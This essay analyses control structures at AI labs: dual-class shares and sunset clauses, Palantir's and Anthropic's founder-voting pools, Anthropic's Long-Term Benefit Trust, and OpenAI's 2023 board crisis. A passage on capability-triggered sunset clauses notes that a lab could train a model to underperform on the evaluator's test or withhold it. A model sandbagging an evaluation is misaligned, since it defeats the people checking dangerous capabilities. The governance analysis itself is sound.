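*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) is a larger study that replaced Kim and Michaely's earlier paper in August 2026. It covers 1,151 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2022. It compares 186 companies that adopted extra votes with companies that kept equal votes, and 224 that gave up extra votes with companies that kept them. Adopting extra votes raised *q* by 0.21 in the same year. The premium lasted about five years and had essentially gone by the tenth. Giving up extra votes lowered *q* at first, but it then recovered.

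Citations to a company's patents, however, rose after it gave some shares extra votes and fell after it removed those votes. In both cases, citations did not return to their old level. The earlier paper reported that dual-class companies became less innovative than others as they matured.

Kim and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a founder works harder on a company that nobody can take away, but also diverts more from it over time. In year *t* the founder diverts a fraction

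*b* = *φ*(1 − *e*^(−*τt*))

of the company's cash, where *φ* is the most the founder will ever take and *τ* is how quickly the founder becomes entrenched. With *φ* at 20% and *τ* at 0.1, both invented for illustration, the founder takes about 10% in year seven and 17% in year twenty. The extra effort is worth more than the diversion while the company is young, and less later on.

In this model, a founder who expects to lose control under a sunset clause has less reason to put in effort at the start, a drawback that advocates of these clauses usually leave out. In support, Kim and colleagues report that moving to equal votes had no visible effect on the value of companies with sunset clauses but lowered it at companies without them. They infer that founders with a clause had weaker incentives all along, so less was lost when their extra votes ended. A simpler possible explanation is that investors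 had known about the clause for years and had already priced it in.

It is also doubtful how much this cost applies to AI labs. The effects on value appeared mainly in industries whose equipment and staff are hard to use elsewhere. AI chips can run almost any company's models, and researchers move easily between rival labs, as some did when they left Thinking Machines.

The Belgian parliament's abolition of dual-class shares in 1934 comes closer to testing a compulsory end to extra votes. Moortgat and colleagues (2025), whose work Adams and Ferreira also review, found that share prices rose at companies that had adopted the structure late in their history and fell slightly at those that had it from the start. Adams and Ferreira warn that the statistical analysis doesn't account for all these companies reacting to the same law at once.

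### The campaign for a seven-year limit

In October 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to refuse new dual-class listings unless the extra votes ended within seven years. Under the proposal, shareholders could renew the extra votes for up to seven years at a time, but only if a majority of each class agreed, with one vote per share. A founder therefore couldn't renew them alone.

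When the exchanges did not act, the Council of Institutional Investors proposed writing the seven-year limit into Delaware company law (*Letter to Delaware State Bar Association*, 2019). It also asked the SEC to seek the power to impose such a limit (IR Impact, *CII ramps up pursuit of dual-class sunsets*, 2019). Two years later it sent senators a draft bill (Maine, *CII urges senators to sunset dual-class stock provisions, require diversity disclosure*, 2021). The International Corporate Governance Network, another investor body, asked the European Union for a limit of seven years or less (Hinks, *Investor body calls on EU for ‘sunset clause’ on dual class shares*, 2024).

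None of this has produced a binding rule in the United States, and SpaceX listed in June 2026 with no end date for its special voting rights. Elsewhere, regulators have been making it easier for companies to give some shares extra votes. Hong Kong and Singapore began to allow dual-class listings in 2018, London relaxed its rules in 2021, and the European Union adopted a directive on multiple-vote shares in 2024.

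### What happened when clauses came due

Groupon, which sells discount vouchers, listed in 2011 with a five-year sunset clause, and its share classes merged on schedule in 2016. The clauses at the chipmaker MaxLinear and the restaurant chain Texas Roadhouse also took effect on schedule. Yelp had a seven-year limit, but its share classes merged early, in 2016, because its special shares had fallen below the 10% threshold.

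In each case, holders of special shares dropped to one vote per share. Some analysts expected a buyer to appear once founders could no longer block a takeover, but none had by 2019, when Fisch and Solomon reviewed these companies. Four examples are too few to show how founders behave as a sunset date approaches, and none of these companies had anything like a frontier model that founders might fight to control.

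The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, shows how a controller can move the end point. Its original charter would have ended the extra votes once special shares fell below a tenth of the total. In December 2020, shareholders replaced that trigger with a final date five years away. The change needed two-thirds of all votes and, as The Trade Desk (2020) announced, a majority vote of the Class A holders. Delaware's Court of Chancery later upheld the change because the company had followed the MFW procedure, which requires an independent committee and a majority of outside shareholders to approve a deal that benefits a controller.

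In 2024 the company's board proposed moving its legal home from Delaware to Nevada. The charter required a two-thirds vote for amendments, and the move would replace the whole charter, but the court ruled that a simple majority was enough. Hogan Lovells' *Court of Chancery rules that supermajority voting provision did not apply* explains that a different section of Delaware law governs such moves, and the charter's drafters had not extended the two-thirds rule to them. The chief executive held about 49% of the votes, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), so he needed few other votes to reach a majority.

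Three months before the final date, the board asked shareholders to postpone it by ten years, to December 22, 2035. Boardroom Alpha's *Trade Desk Inc* lists the extension and a waiver of jury trials in a single proposal, so shareholders could not accept one and refuse the other. Minerva Analytics, which advises investors on voting, noted that the three largest Class A shareholders held 23.8% of that class but only 12.1% of the total votes. It warned that such extensions could become common where founders have enough votes to approve them.

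*Extending Dual Class Stock* proposes stating the conditions for any extension in the first charter, before investors buy. The Trade Desk's history suggests that those conditions should require a separate vote of ordinary shareholders and cover mergers and moves to another state as well as amendments.

### A seven-year clause at an AI lab

If a lab went public in 2026 and adopted the seven-year limit, its founder would keep full control until 2033. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, there is about a 22% chance that the clause would end the founder's control too late, after machines had reached that level.

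The real risk is probably higher, because a founder could misuse systems that can do most of a company's own work, and those would come before machines that are better than people at everything. The survey is also three years old, and AI has advanced quickly since.

A clause tied to what the models can do would avoid guessing the year. Fisch and Solomon don't discuss AI, but they prefer triggers based on events that make founder control less desirable. The development of a model that lets one person do without thousands of employees is such an event. Delaware law would allow this clause because it lets voting rights depend on facts outside the charter, including a decision by a named person or body, so long as the charter clearly explains how those facts affect the rights. For example, a charter could convert all special shares 30 days after a named evaluator reports that any of the company's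 models, released or not, can complete half of a fixed set of month-long engineering projects without human help.

This would be harder to verify than to write. The evaluator would need access to unreleased models, and the founder's staff would decide what to hand over. They could withhold the best model, train it to do badly on the test, or stop development just short of the threshold. The test might also become outdated, since projects that look demanding in 2026 could turn out to be easy for a model that poses little danger.

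Reversing the default would discourage concealment. The special shares would convert unless the evaluator certified each year that the company's best model was still below the line, so a founder who denied the evaluator access would lose the extra votes. This would make the evaluator powerful, so the founder should not be able to choose, pay or dismiss it.

A cruder trigger could use figures that accountants already audit, such as the ratio of computing spending to staff spending. These figures are harder to fake but only loosely related to danger, because a lab might buy more chips just to serve more customers.

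Any such threshold would have to be set well below the capability that people fear. Conversion changes only the shareholder vote, and replacing the founder as chief executive could take months more. If capabilities were improving quickly, the models could pass the dangerous level in that time.

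## Votes pooled among several founders

A sunset clause leaves one founder in control until the clause takes effect. Some companies instead give the extra votes to a group of founders, under rules that stop any member from casting them alone. Each founder therefore needs allies from the start. The number needed depends on the size of the group and on who can leave or be removed.

### Palantir's three founders

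Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, listed its shares in 2020 with a structure that pools the votes of its founders, Stephen Cohen, Peter Thiel and chief executive Alexander Karp. According to a filing in the Delaware Court of Chancery, a committee of four independent directors agreed the terms with the founders, who swapped some of their high-vote Class B shares for new Class F shares.

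Class F shares have no fixed number of votes. Palantir's *Exhibit 4.2*, a description of its stock, explains that they generally carry however many votes bring the founders' total to 49.999999%, provided the founders keep a minimum holding. If the founders' other shares carry *f* votes and everyone else's carry *o*, the number of Class F votes, *c*, must satisfy

(*c* + *f*) / (*c* + *f* + *o*) = 0.49999999

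which makes *c* almost exactly *o* − *f*. When a founder sells shares, *f* falls, *o* rises, and Class F gains enough votes to fill the gap. A total just short of half also keeps the founders below the stock exchange's threshold for a controlled company. Yet on most matters they lose only if nearly every other shareholder turns out and votes against them.

Under Palantir's *Voting Agreement* (2020), the founders give Wilmington Trust, a trust company, proxies to vote their ordinary shares. A separate voting trust holds the Class F shares. Wilmington Trust votes the whole block as a majority of the participating founders instruct, so any two of the three can direct all the votes, including those of the founder they outvote.

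No founder can therefore dominate the pool while all three take part. But if two of them left the arrangement, the third would seem to control nearly half of Palantir's votes alone, as long as he still met the minimum holding.

A single founder can also have some independent power, because the founders can exclude certain shares from the voting agreement, and those shares still count towards the 49.999999%. If the founders have 1,000 of 2,000 votes and one of them holds 100 of these in excluded shares, the other two can direct 900 votes, or 45%, while he casts his 100 as he likes. He can't win a vote alone, but he can put an otherwise near-certain victory for the other two in doubt.

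### Anthropic's single share

In August 2026, Weinberg and Pau reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Anthropic was preparing extra votes for its founders. A month later, the company was asking shareholders to approve the plan, which The Information compared to Palantir's in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

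Ordinary ten-vote shares would not have kept Anthropic's founders in control for long. The seven founders each own about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg, and together they own close to a tenth of the company. Each has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Once they do, they will own about 2% of the company between them, and ten votes a share would give them only about 17% of the vote.

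Anthropic's solution was the Class F share, which has no economic rights and belongs to the founders' company, called the Founder LLC. To make up 50.1% of the general vote when the Class A shares cast *a* votes in total, the Class F share carries

*c* = (0.501 / 0.499) × *a*

or about 1.004 votes for each Class A vote. Issuing more Class A stock raises *a*, and *c* rises in step. Palantir's formula subtracts the votes that its founders already hold, whereas Anthropic's founders have their Class A votes on top of the 50.1%.

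Dario and Daniela Amodei share the Founder LLC with Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began, and the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder. But he has no say over the LLC's share, according to Dina (2026) in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

The four founders needed to direct the share own about 5% of Anthropic between them, and would own about 1% after the promised gifts.

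### What the share decides

The Class F share decides the election of three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the two powers together as if they were percentages of the same vote.

The founders gained a board seat from the change. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, common shareholders elected two directors before the listing, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected a third. The founders' share now decides all three seats. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, but their Class N shares are nonvoting.

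Mergers and charter changes normally also need the board's approval, so the founders can block them but can't force them through against the directors the trust elects. Changes to the trust's own powers follow a separate procedure in which employees also vote. But Delaware law lets shareholders amend a company's bylaws without the board, so four founders may be able to rewrite Anthropic's bylaws alone unless its charter requires a larger majority.

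The founders' share of the votes gives them no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who answers to the board. It also doesn't restrain his day-to-day decisions. He needs three other founders to carry a shareholder vote, but he can instruct staff without their agreement.

Vacancies on the board could give the founders' three seats more power than their number suggests. Before the listing, loops reports, the chief executive could break a tied board vote, and one of the trust's four seats was empty. If that rule survived the listing, the three directors the founders elect could outvote the trust's remaining three whenever one trust seat was vacant, provided the founders' three included Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

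### How the deadlock rule works

When no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders back a merger, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes are for the merger, 60% of the Class F votes also count for it, and it passes with 60% overall.

When all seven founders vote on a yes-or-no question, one side always has at least four votes. The deadlock rule will therefore seldom apply while all seven remain, unless a founder abstains to let the other shareholders decide. With six or four founders, the vote can split evenly without any abstention.

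In a deadlock, the founders' own Class A shares would also matter. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei votes more shares than he owns, because two charities have given him irrevocable proxies for their Anthropic shares. Those votes have little effect when the Class F votes are cast as a block, but more when the Class A holders decide.

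### The deciding group as founders leave

With *n* founders remaining, the deciding group is the smallest whole number of founders greater than *n*/2. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, are siblings. If they always voted together, they would need fewer allies than any other founder. The last column gives the pair's chance of winning a yes-or-no vote if each of the other founders voted at random.

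| Founders remaining | Deciding group | Allies the Amodeis would need | Chance that the pair wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 4 | 2 of 5 | 81% |
| 6 | 4 | 2 of 4 | 69% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 of 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | None | 100% |

The pair does worse with four or six founders because ties go to the Class A holders. By comparison, a founder who votes independently in a group of seven would be on the winning side 66% of the time.

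If the group shrinks to three and two of them are the Amodeis, the siblings can together decide every general shareholder vote, including the elections for their own board seats. They would still have to agree with each other, but the founders who could have outvoted them would have left the group.

Real founders don't vote at random. The seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed united since, and some have known each other for more than a decade. This probably makes a sudden grab for power by one of them less likely to succeed unnoticed. It also makes four of them less likely to oppose a chief executive they have trusted for years, who is also their boss and can affect their jobs.

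Private agreements could shrink the deciding group further. If four founders agreed to always vote with the majority of their group, three of them would control the share. If those three made the same agreement, two would. An LLC could ban such agreements and require members to disclose any they have made, but no rule could stop a member from habitually deferring to another.

### Departure, expulsion and successors

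Founders can lose their place in the LLC against their will if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause", according to a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The story doesn't say who decides whether there is cause, which matters a great deal.

If the board decides whether to remove a founder from the group, the directors elected by the trust could remove one who had abused the position. If the other founders decide, a majority could expel its opponents. If losing a job at Anthropic for cause is enough for removal, the chief executive might be able to change the group by dismissing its members. With two allies and four opponents, he would lose a vote 4–3. Dismissing one opponent would tie the group and leave the decision to the Class A holders, and dismissing a second would let him win 3–2. A pool meant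 to restrain the chief executive should therefore leave removals to people he cannot appoint or dismiss.

The limit on selling shares seems very loose. Lichtenberg reports that founders can keep their say even after giving away 98% of their stock. For someone with 240 million shares, the remaining 2% would be 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the offer price of $83 but less than 0.03% of the company. The low limit lets founders keep their promises to charity without losing influence, but it also means that their votes will soon have almost no connection to what they stand to gain or lose as investors.

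The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. This headcount-based sunset clause should prevent what seems possible at Palantir, where the last founder could inherit the whole pool. But if the share keeps its full votes during the 90 days and only one founder is left, that person could control the general vote until the share ends. Suspending the share as soon as the number of founders fell below three would prevent this.

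Successors could keep the share in place for a long time. According to Dina, each founder can name successors in a ranked list and keep it confidential. Reuters reports that successors count towards the minimum of three, so the share could outlast most or all of the people whose judgement is supposed to justify it. Outsiders also can't check how independent the successors would be. For example, several founders might have named people who owe their careers to the same colleague.

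### Stewardship and its critics

Anthropic justifies the share by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In its filing, the company warns that the structure could lead to decisions that hurt its finances and the value of Class A shares. It also says that it has already passed up revenue, for instance by choosing to use its computing power for research and safety instead of building image and video generators.

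That decision is some evidence of the founders' priorities, but they made it before the Class F share existed, so it doesn't show that they needed 50.1% of the vote to make it. Anthropic could reply that it was a private company then, and that public shareholders might be less patient. But even without the Class F share, public shareholders could elect only three of the seven directors, so the trust's majority would give the board considerable protection from them.

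Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, objects that investors must trust the founders' stewardship because no Class A vote can change it. The problem affects more than investors, because a pool stops one member from acting alone but leaves the other shareholders unable to correct a bad judgement that four founders make together. Seven people who worked at the same two companies and hold similar views about AI may well make the same mistake.

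Mowshowitz concludes that the founders "will largely run Anthropic indefinitely" through the share. That overstates the share's power, because it doesn't elect most of the board. The claim is closer to the truth if it also takes into account the founders' jobs, since they are the chief executive, the president and several of the senior staff. Mowshowitz expects the trust to take over once enough founders have left, but that may not happen for decades if successors keep replacing them.

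## A trust that elects most of the board: Anthropic

Anthropic's founders decide its general shareholder votes, but those votes fill only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five outsiders with no financial stake in the company, fills the other four. The trustees could therefore elect a board majority willing to dismiss the chief executive, which outside shareholders at Meta and SpaceX cannot do. But one of the four seats comes with conditions, and the trustees would lose their majority if they lost a single seat.

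### The design of 2023

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021, then revised it with lawyers and scholars, who also searched it for weaknesses. When Anthropic published the revised version in 2023, it called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to offer as an example to others.

Anthropic justifies the trust by the harm AI could do to people who have no dealings with the company. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over the risks they accept, but the general public has no contract with an AI lab and can't charge it for the dangers it creates. Because directors answer only to shareholders, Anthropic made the trust a shareholder and gave it the job of taking those dangers into account.

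The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Its trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance profit with its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Most trusts instead exist to benefit named people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them.

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so Delaware law lets the trust agreement give that task to somebody else. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the agreement names the company itself and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. If the trustees became too timid to protect the public, only the company they are supposed to watch and these shareholders would have a right under the agreement to take them to court.

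Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, another charity. Since then, trustees have elected their own successors, though they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive.

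Each trustee's term lasts one year. Morley and colleagues present this as accountability, because trustees must regularly satisfy their peers. The short term also makes dissent risky. If a simple majority decides, three trustees who agree can decline to renew the other two and replace them with people they prefer.

### How the trust filled its seats

The trust gained its seats in stages. Under the original plan, it would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. It would have a majority within four years regardless of fundraising. Anthropic wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure, and it thought a young company works best with few people to consult.

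The trustees were slow to elect directors. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI lab governance, notes in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that they were due to elect their first in September 2023. Anthropic did not announce their choice, Jay Kreps of the data company Confluent, until May 2024. The charter, which Stein-Perlman obtained from the state of Delaware, tied part of the phase-in to when the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Outside estimates put the total at $13.7 billion by November 2024, so the trust was probably entitled to more directors well before it elected them.

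Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined the board in May 2025. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who also served in the first Trump White House, followed in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined in April. By then the board had grown to seven members, and the trust had elected four of them. Kreps resigned in May and his seat was still empty in late October, so the trust's directors had been a majority of the sitting board for about a month in more than three years.

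Even four directors elected by the trust could not have decided everything on their own. loops reports that under earlier versions of the charter, certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement also needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by investors with preferred shares. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, so the trust's four would have needed another director's support. Anthropic dropped this condition from its charter in September 2026.

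### One share, four directors

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and they began trading on November 19, 2026. Lichtenberg explains that the company now has five classes of common stock, of which only Class A was for sale. The trust owns one Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the authorised directors. It carries no economic rights and no vote on other shareholder matters.

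| Seats | Who fills them after the listing | Directors in late October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | The founders' company, through its 50.1% of the general vote | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi |
| Four | The trust, through its Class T share | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, first joined as the preferred investors' choice.

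The trustees can't appoint the company's chief executive, set its strategy or halt a model's release themselves. In 2023 Anthropic said it did not expect them to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted them to focus on extreme events, for example by ensuring that the company's leaders test models for catastrophic risks and protect the models from theft by foreign states, even if a rival gets to market first.

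The trustees can't give orders to the directors they elect. Those directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and may conclude in good faith that the trustees are wrong. If they do, the trustees' only formal remedy is to replace them.

### What the trustees get to know

The charter entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain actions that could greatly change the company or its business. The two examples in *loops* are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares.

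Anthropic and its lawyers mention only notice in their accounts of this right. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, overstates it by saying the trust can block important decisions. To stop a sale, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or elect new ones, so they need enough warning to meet, choose candidates and seat them before the deal closes.

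Neither example would cover a chief executive who secretly uses a powerful model inside the company, as Mara Lind did at the fictional Halden AI, because the model stays in the company and no shares are transferred. The trustees would have to rely on their broader right to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse some requests, such as those that would reveal customers' confidential information or involve a clearly unreasonable expense. A more basic weakness is that trustees can request records only of a project they already suspect. Requiring the company to routinely report the largest internal uses of its computers would help the trustees more than broadening their right to request information.

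### The designated seat

The prospectus revealed a limit on the trust's power that Anthropic had not mentioned in 2023. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, one of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trustees choose someone for that seat, or try to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse, and the decision then passes to Anthropic's employees.

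The employees vote through Class E shares, which Anthropic issues to all staff except the co-founders. These shares have no economic rights and carry votes on only a few matters.

Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules would normally keep her off it, but *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story republished by KSL, explains that Anthropic has used an exemption for controlled companies, a status it has because of the trust's power over the board. That power has therefore allowed a founder to sit on the committee that can refuse the trust's choice.

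One seat matters this much because the founders already fill three seats. The table assumes that directors elected by the same side vote together, which they may not do in practice.

| The designated seat | Trust's other directors | Founders' directors | Who wins a split vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held by the trust's choice | 3 | 3 | The trust's side, 4–3 |
| Held by someone the trust wanted to replace | 3 | 3 | Whichever side that person joins |
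| Empty | 3 | 3 | Nobody, unless the chief executive can break ties |
| Empty, with another trust seat also empty | 2 | 3 | The founders' side, 3–2 |

If the chief executive's tie-breaking vote survived the listing unchanged, it does not apply when he has a conflict of interest. He could not use it to save his own job, but a motion to dismiss him would fail on a 3–3 tie anyway. The vote would matter more when the founders' directors wanted to do something, such as approve a risky project, and the trust's directors objected.

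The trust's directors would still have one defence, which is to stay away from board meetings. Delaware's default attendance rule counts empty seats, so a board of seven needs four directors present, and the founders' three could not meet without at least one of the trust's. Under the same rule, the trust's three could not meet alone to dismiss the chief executive.

The designated seat also has a reasonable purpose. Without it, three trustees could replace most of the board of one of the world's most valuable companies, and shareholders could not vote them out. Someone who persuaded, bribed or threatened those three could take over the company through its main safeguard. Requiring a second group to agree makes this harder, and employees know more about Anthropic than almost any other group.

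But the chief executive also has more influence over employees than over anyone else. He can promote or dismiss them, and many own shares that may lose value if the board removes him. 凤凰网 compares the rule to the revolt that returned Sam Altman to OpenAI, and suggests that Anthropic has turned that kind of staff power into a formal procedure. A staff vote on a director during a dispute could easily become a vote on whether employees like the chief executive. A secret ballot run by an outside firm would reduce the pressure on employees but not their financial interest in the result.

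If employees can only accept or reject the trustees' candidate, the trustees can keep proposing people until one is accepted, although the seat stays empty in the meantime. If employees can choose their own candidate, the trust in practice controls only three seats.

The trustees' best protection is to act before a dispute starts. A board normally appoints its own committees, so unless the charter or bylaws prevent it, the four trust-elected directors could use their majority to replace the nominating committee's members. Once the designated seat is empty, the board is split 3–3 and can't make that change.

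### Changing or ending the trust

Anthropic wanted a structure that was hard to dismantle but possible to repair if it worked badly. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make major changes under the 2023 rules. The trustees and shareholders could agree on them. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and directors could also agree on them. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees, and the required majority increased as the trust gained power.

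The last route worried early critics because Anthropic did not say how large the supermajority had to be. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman questioned whether the trust had any power that investors could not take back. He later argued that nobody could judge the rule without knowing the thresholds and who held the votes.

凤凰网 now reports that after the founders' control ends, the trust will continue until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to abolish it, or until the trust decides to withdraw and the board agrees. If the 85% is a share of all Class A votes, including uncast ones, not voting will have the same effect as voting to keep the trust. If a fifth of the votes went uncast, even a unanimous vote to abolish it would reach only 80%. Amazon and Google could not vote because their Class N shares are nonvoting, though an unaffiliated buyer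 of those shares generally could.

If the same threshold applied to the general vote while the founders still held their special share, they could block abolition alone, since everyone else together has only 49.9%. To pass it, they would need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A shareholders, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

However, a chief executive who wanted to escape the trust would probably be a greater danger to it than abolition by investors. Such an executive would try to keep the support of the founders and employees. Mowshowitz believes those two groups can overrule the trust, and the designated seat shows how they could do so without amending any document. The nominating committee could refuse the trustees' candidate, and if the employees supported the committee, the trust would no longer have a dependable majority.

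### When the founders' share ends

The founders can choose to give up their special share ten years after the listing, and it also ends if too few of them remain. According to KSL, Anthropic's board will then split into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. Many companies once used such staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually.

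On a board of seven, the groups would presumably have two, two and three seats. While the trust exists, a hostile buyer could win only the three seats that the trust doesn't control. Without the trust, the buyer would need to win at least two annual elections to gain a majority, because no group would have four seats.

Staggered three-year terms for directors could also slow down the trustees, whose own terms last one year. Delaware law usually requires cause to remove directors from a staggered board. If that rule applied to the trust's four directors, and their seats were spread over all three groups, the trustees would need three annual elections to replace them all. The charter can preserve the trustees' right to remove directors at any time, and it should do so clearly, because changing the board over two years would do little to stop someone who is misusing a model now.

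Anthropic has also considered what would happen if someone with no commitment to its mission obtained the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but those provisions are a weak substitute for trustees who care about the mission, because they leave directors a lot of discretion.

### Who the trustees are

Shah, the chair, was the only one of the original five trustees still serving in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names the other trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July; and Stubbs, who filled one of two vacancies.

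The best argument for the trust is that its trustees can act without a financial interest in the result. If Anthropic delays a profitable model for three months, the founders, staff and other shareholders may lose money, but the trustees won't. The trustees can also appoint board members, unlike an advisory council, whose advice a chief executive can ignore.

That independence suffered in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of the job affected anything he did as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for a senior post at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who can offer it. A rule barring trustees from working for the company for several years after they leave the trust would remove that incentive with little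 downside.

The founders' part in choosing the first five trustees matters less now that four of them have left, but it still has some influence because those trustees elected their successors, who elected the next ones. Before each election, the trustees had to hear the chief executive's views. Hospital and university boards often choose their own successors too. This can preserve a mission for generations, but also a shared blind spot, because nobody outside the group can insist on a different sort of member.

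A more serious objection concerns the trustees' knowledge of AI. Anthropic says the trust has expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in October were a global health executive, a defence analyst, an economist and an astrophysicist, none of them known mainly for work on AI safety. The first trustees included Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, according to Stokel-Walker. When Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic noted that he had co-led California's working group on frontier models. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

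Anthropic could reply that the trustees' job is to choose good directors, which requires judgement more than technical skill, and that they can draw on the company's resources when they need help. This reply would be stronger if the trustees had chosen a director with the missing expertise. The trust elected both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has relevant experience, since a drug company must show that its products are safe before it sells them. But neither man has a background in how an AI system might deceive the people testing it. The empty seats on the trust and the board in October gave the trustees an obvious chance to add that expertise.

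### What the listing made public

Before the listing, outsiders knew the trust mainly from Anthropic's own descriptions and from charters that private individuals had bought from the state of Delaware. The trust agreement was private, and so was a voting agreement that probably binds the trust, as loops inferred from the charter. Such an agreement could restrict whom the trustees may elect, which would give them less power than the charter suggests.

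The prospectus disclosed the designated seat, the employees' votes, the board's committees, and the plan for staggered terms. Companies that go public in the United States must also file their charter and bylaws. Anthropic set up a website for the listing that included a letter from the founders, an investor presentation, and a page of documents and common questions.

loops had hoped that the trust and voting agreements would come out as part of the listing, but it is not clear that they did. The trust agreement matters most for questions that the charter doesn't settle, such as how many trustees must agree, on what grounds they can remove a colleague, and what happens if they split 2–2 while a seat is empty. None of this is commercially sensitive, and Anthropic could publish it without telling a competitor anything useful.

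### Has the trust changed a decision?

The trustees are not publicly known to have removed a director or forced Anthropic to reverse a decision. The best candidate for an example of their influence is the release of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, reportedly with the trustees' encouragement. But the company's leaders also favoured caution, so the episode does not show what would happen if they and the trustees disagreed.

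Kahn reports that the trustees advise Anthropic's leadership on major decisions, especially about AI's risks. Executives have good reason to listen to advisers who can replace most of the board. Successful advice will rarely leave a public trace, so it is hard for outsiders to tell an effective trust from a deferential one. Anthropic could show the difference by publishing a yearly list of the matters on which the trustees advised it and saying where it did not follow their advice.

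The trustees' handling of the board seats they fill is easier to judge, and it is not encouraging. They left one seat vacant from May until at least late October 2026, while Anthropic prepared its listing and the founders' special share. Throughout that period, the trust's directors were not a majority of the sitting board.

The designated seat probably dates from the same months, since loops' account of the charter in force in early October mentions no such condition. The condition weakens the trustees' hold on the seat that gives them a majority. If the 2023 rules on amendments still applied, Anthropic needed either the trustees' consent to add it or a supermajority of shareholders large enough to overrule them.

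## A board that dismissed its chief executive: OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned to the job in less than five days. Testimony in Elon Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI has made Altman's dismissal the best-documented attempt to remove the head of a frontier AI lab. Anthropic's trustees are not known to have used their power against a chief executive.

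### A board that nobody could vote out

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, partly to prevent any one person from controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. Altman told the jury that nobody should control AGI alone, "no matter how good their intents are" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He recalled that his co-founders asked Musk, who wanted control of OpenAI, what would happen to that control when he died, and that Musk suggested it might pass to his children.

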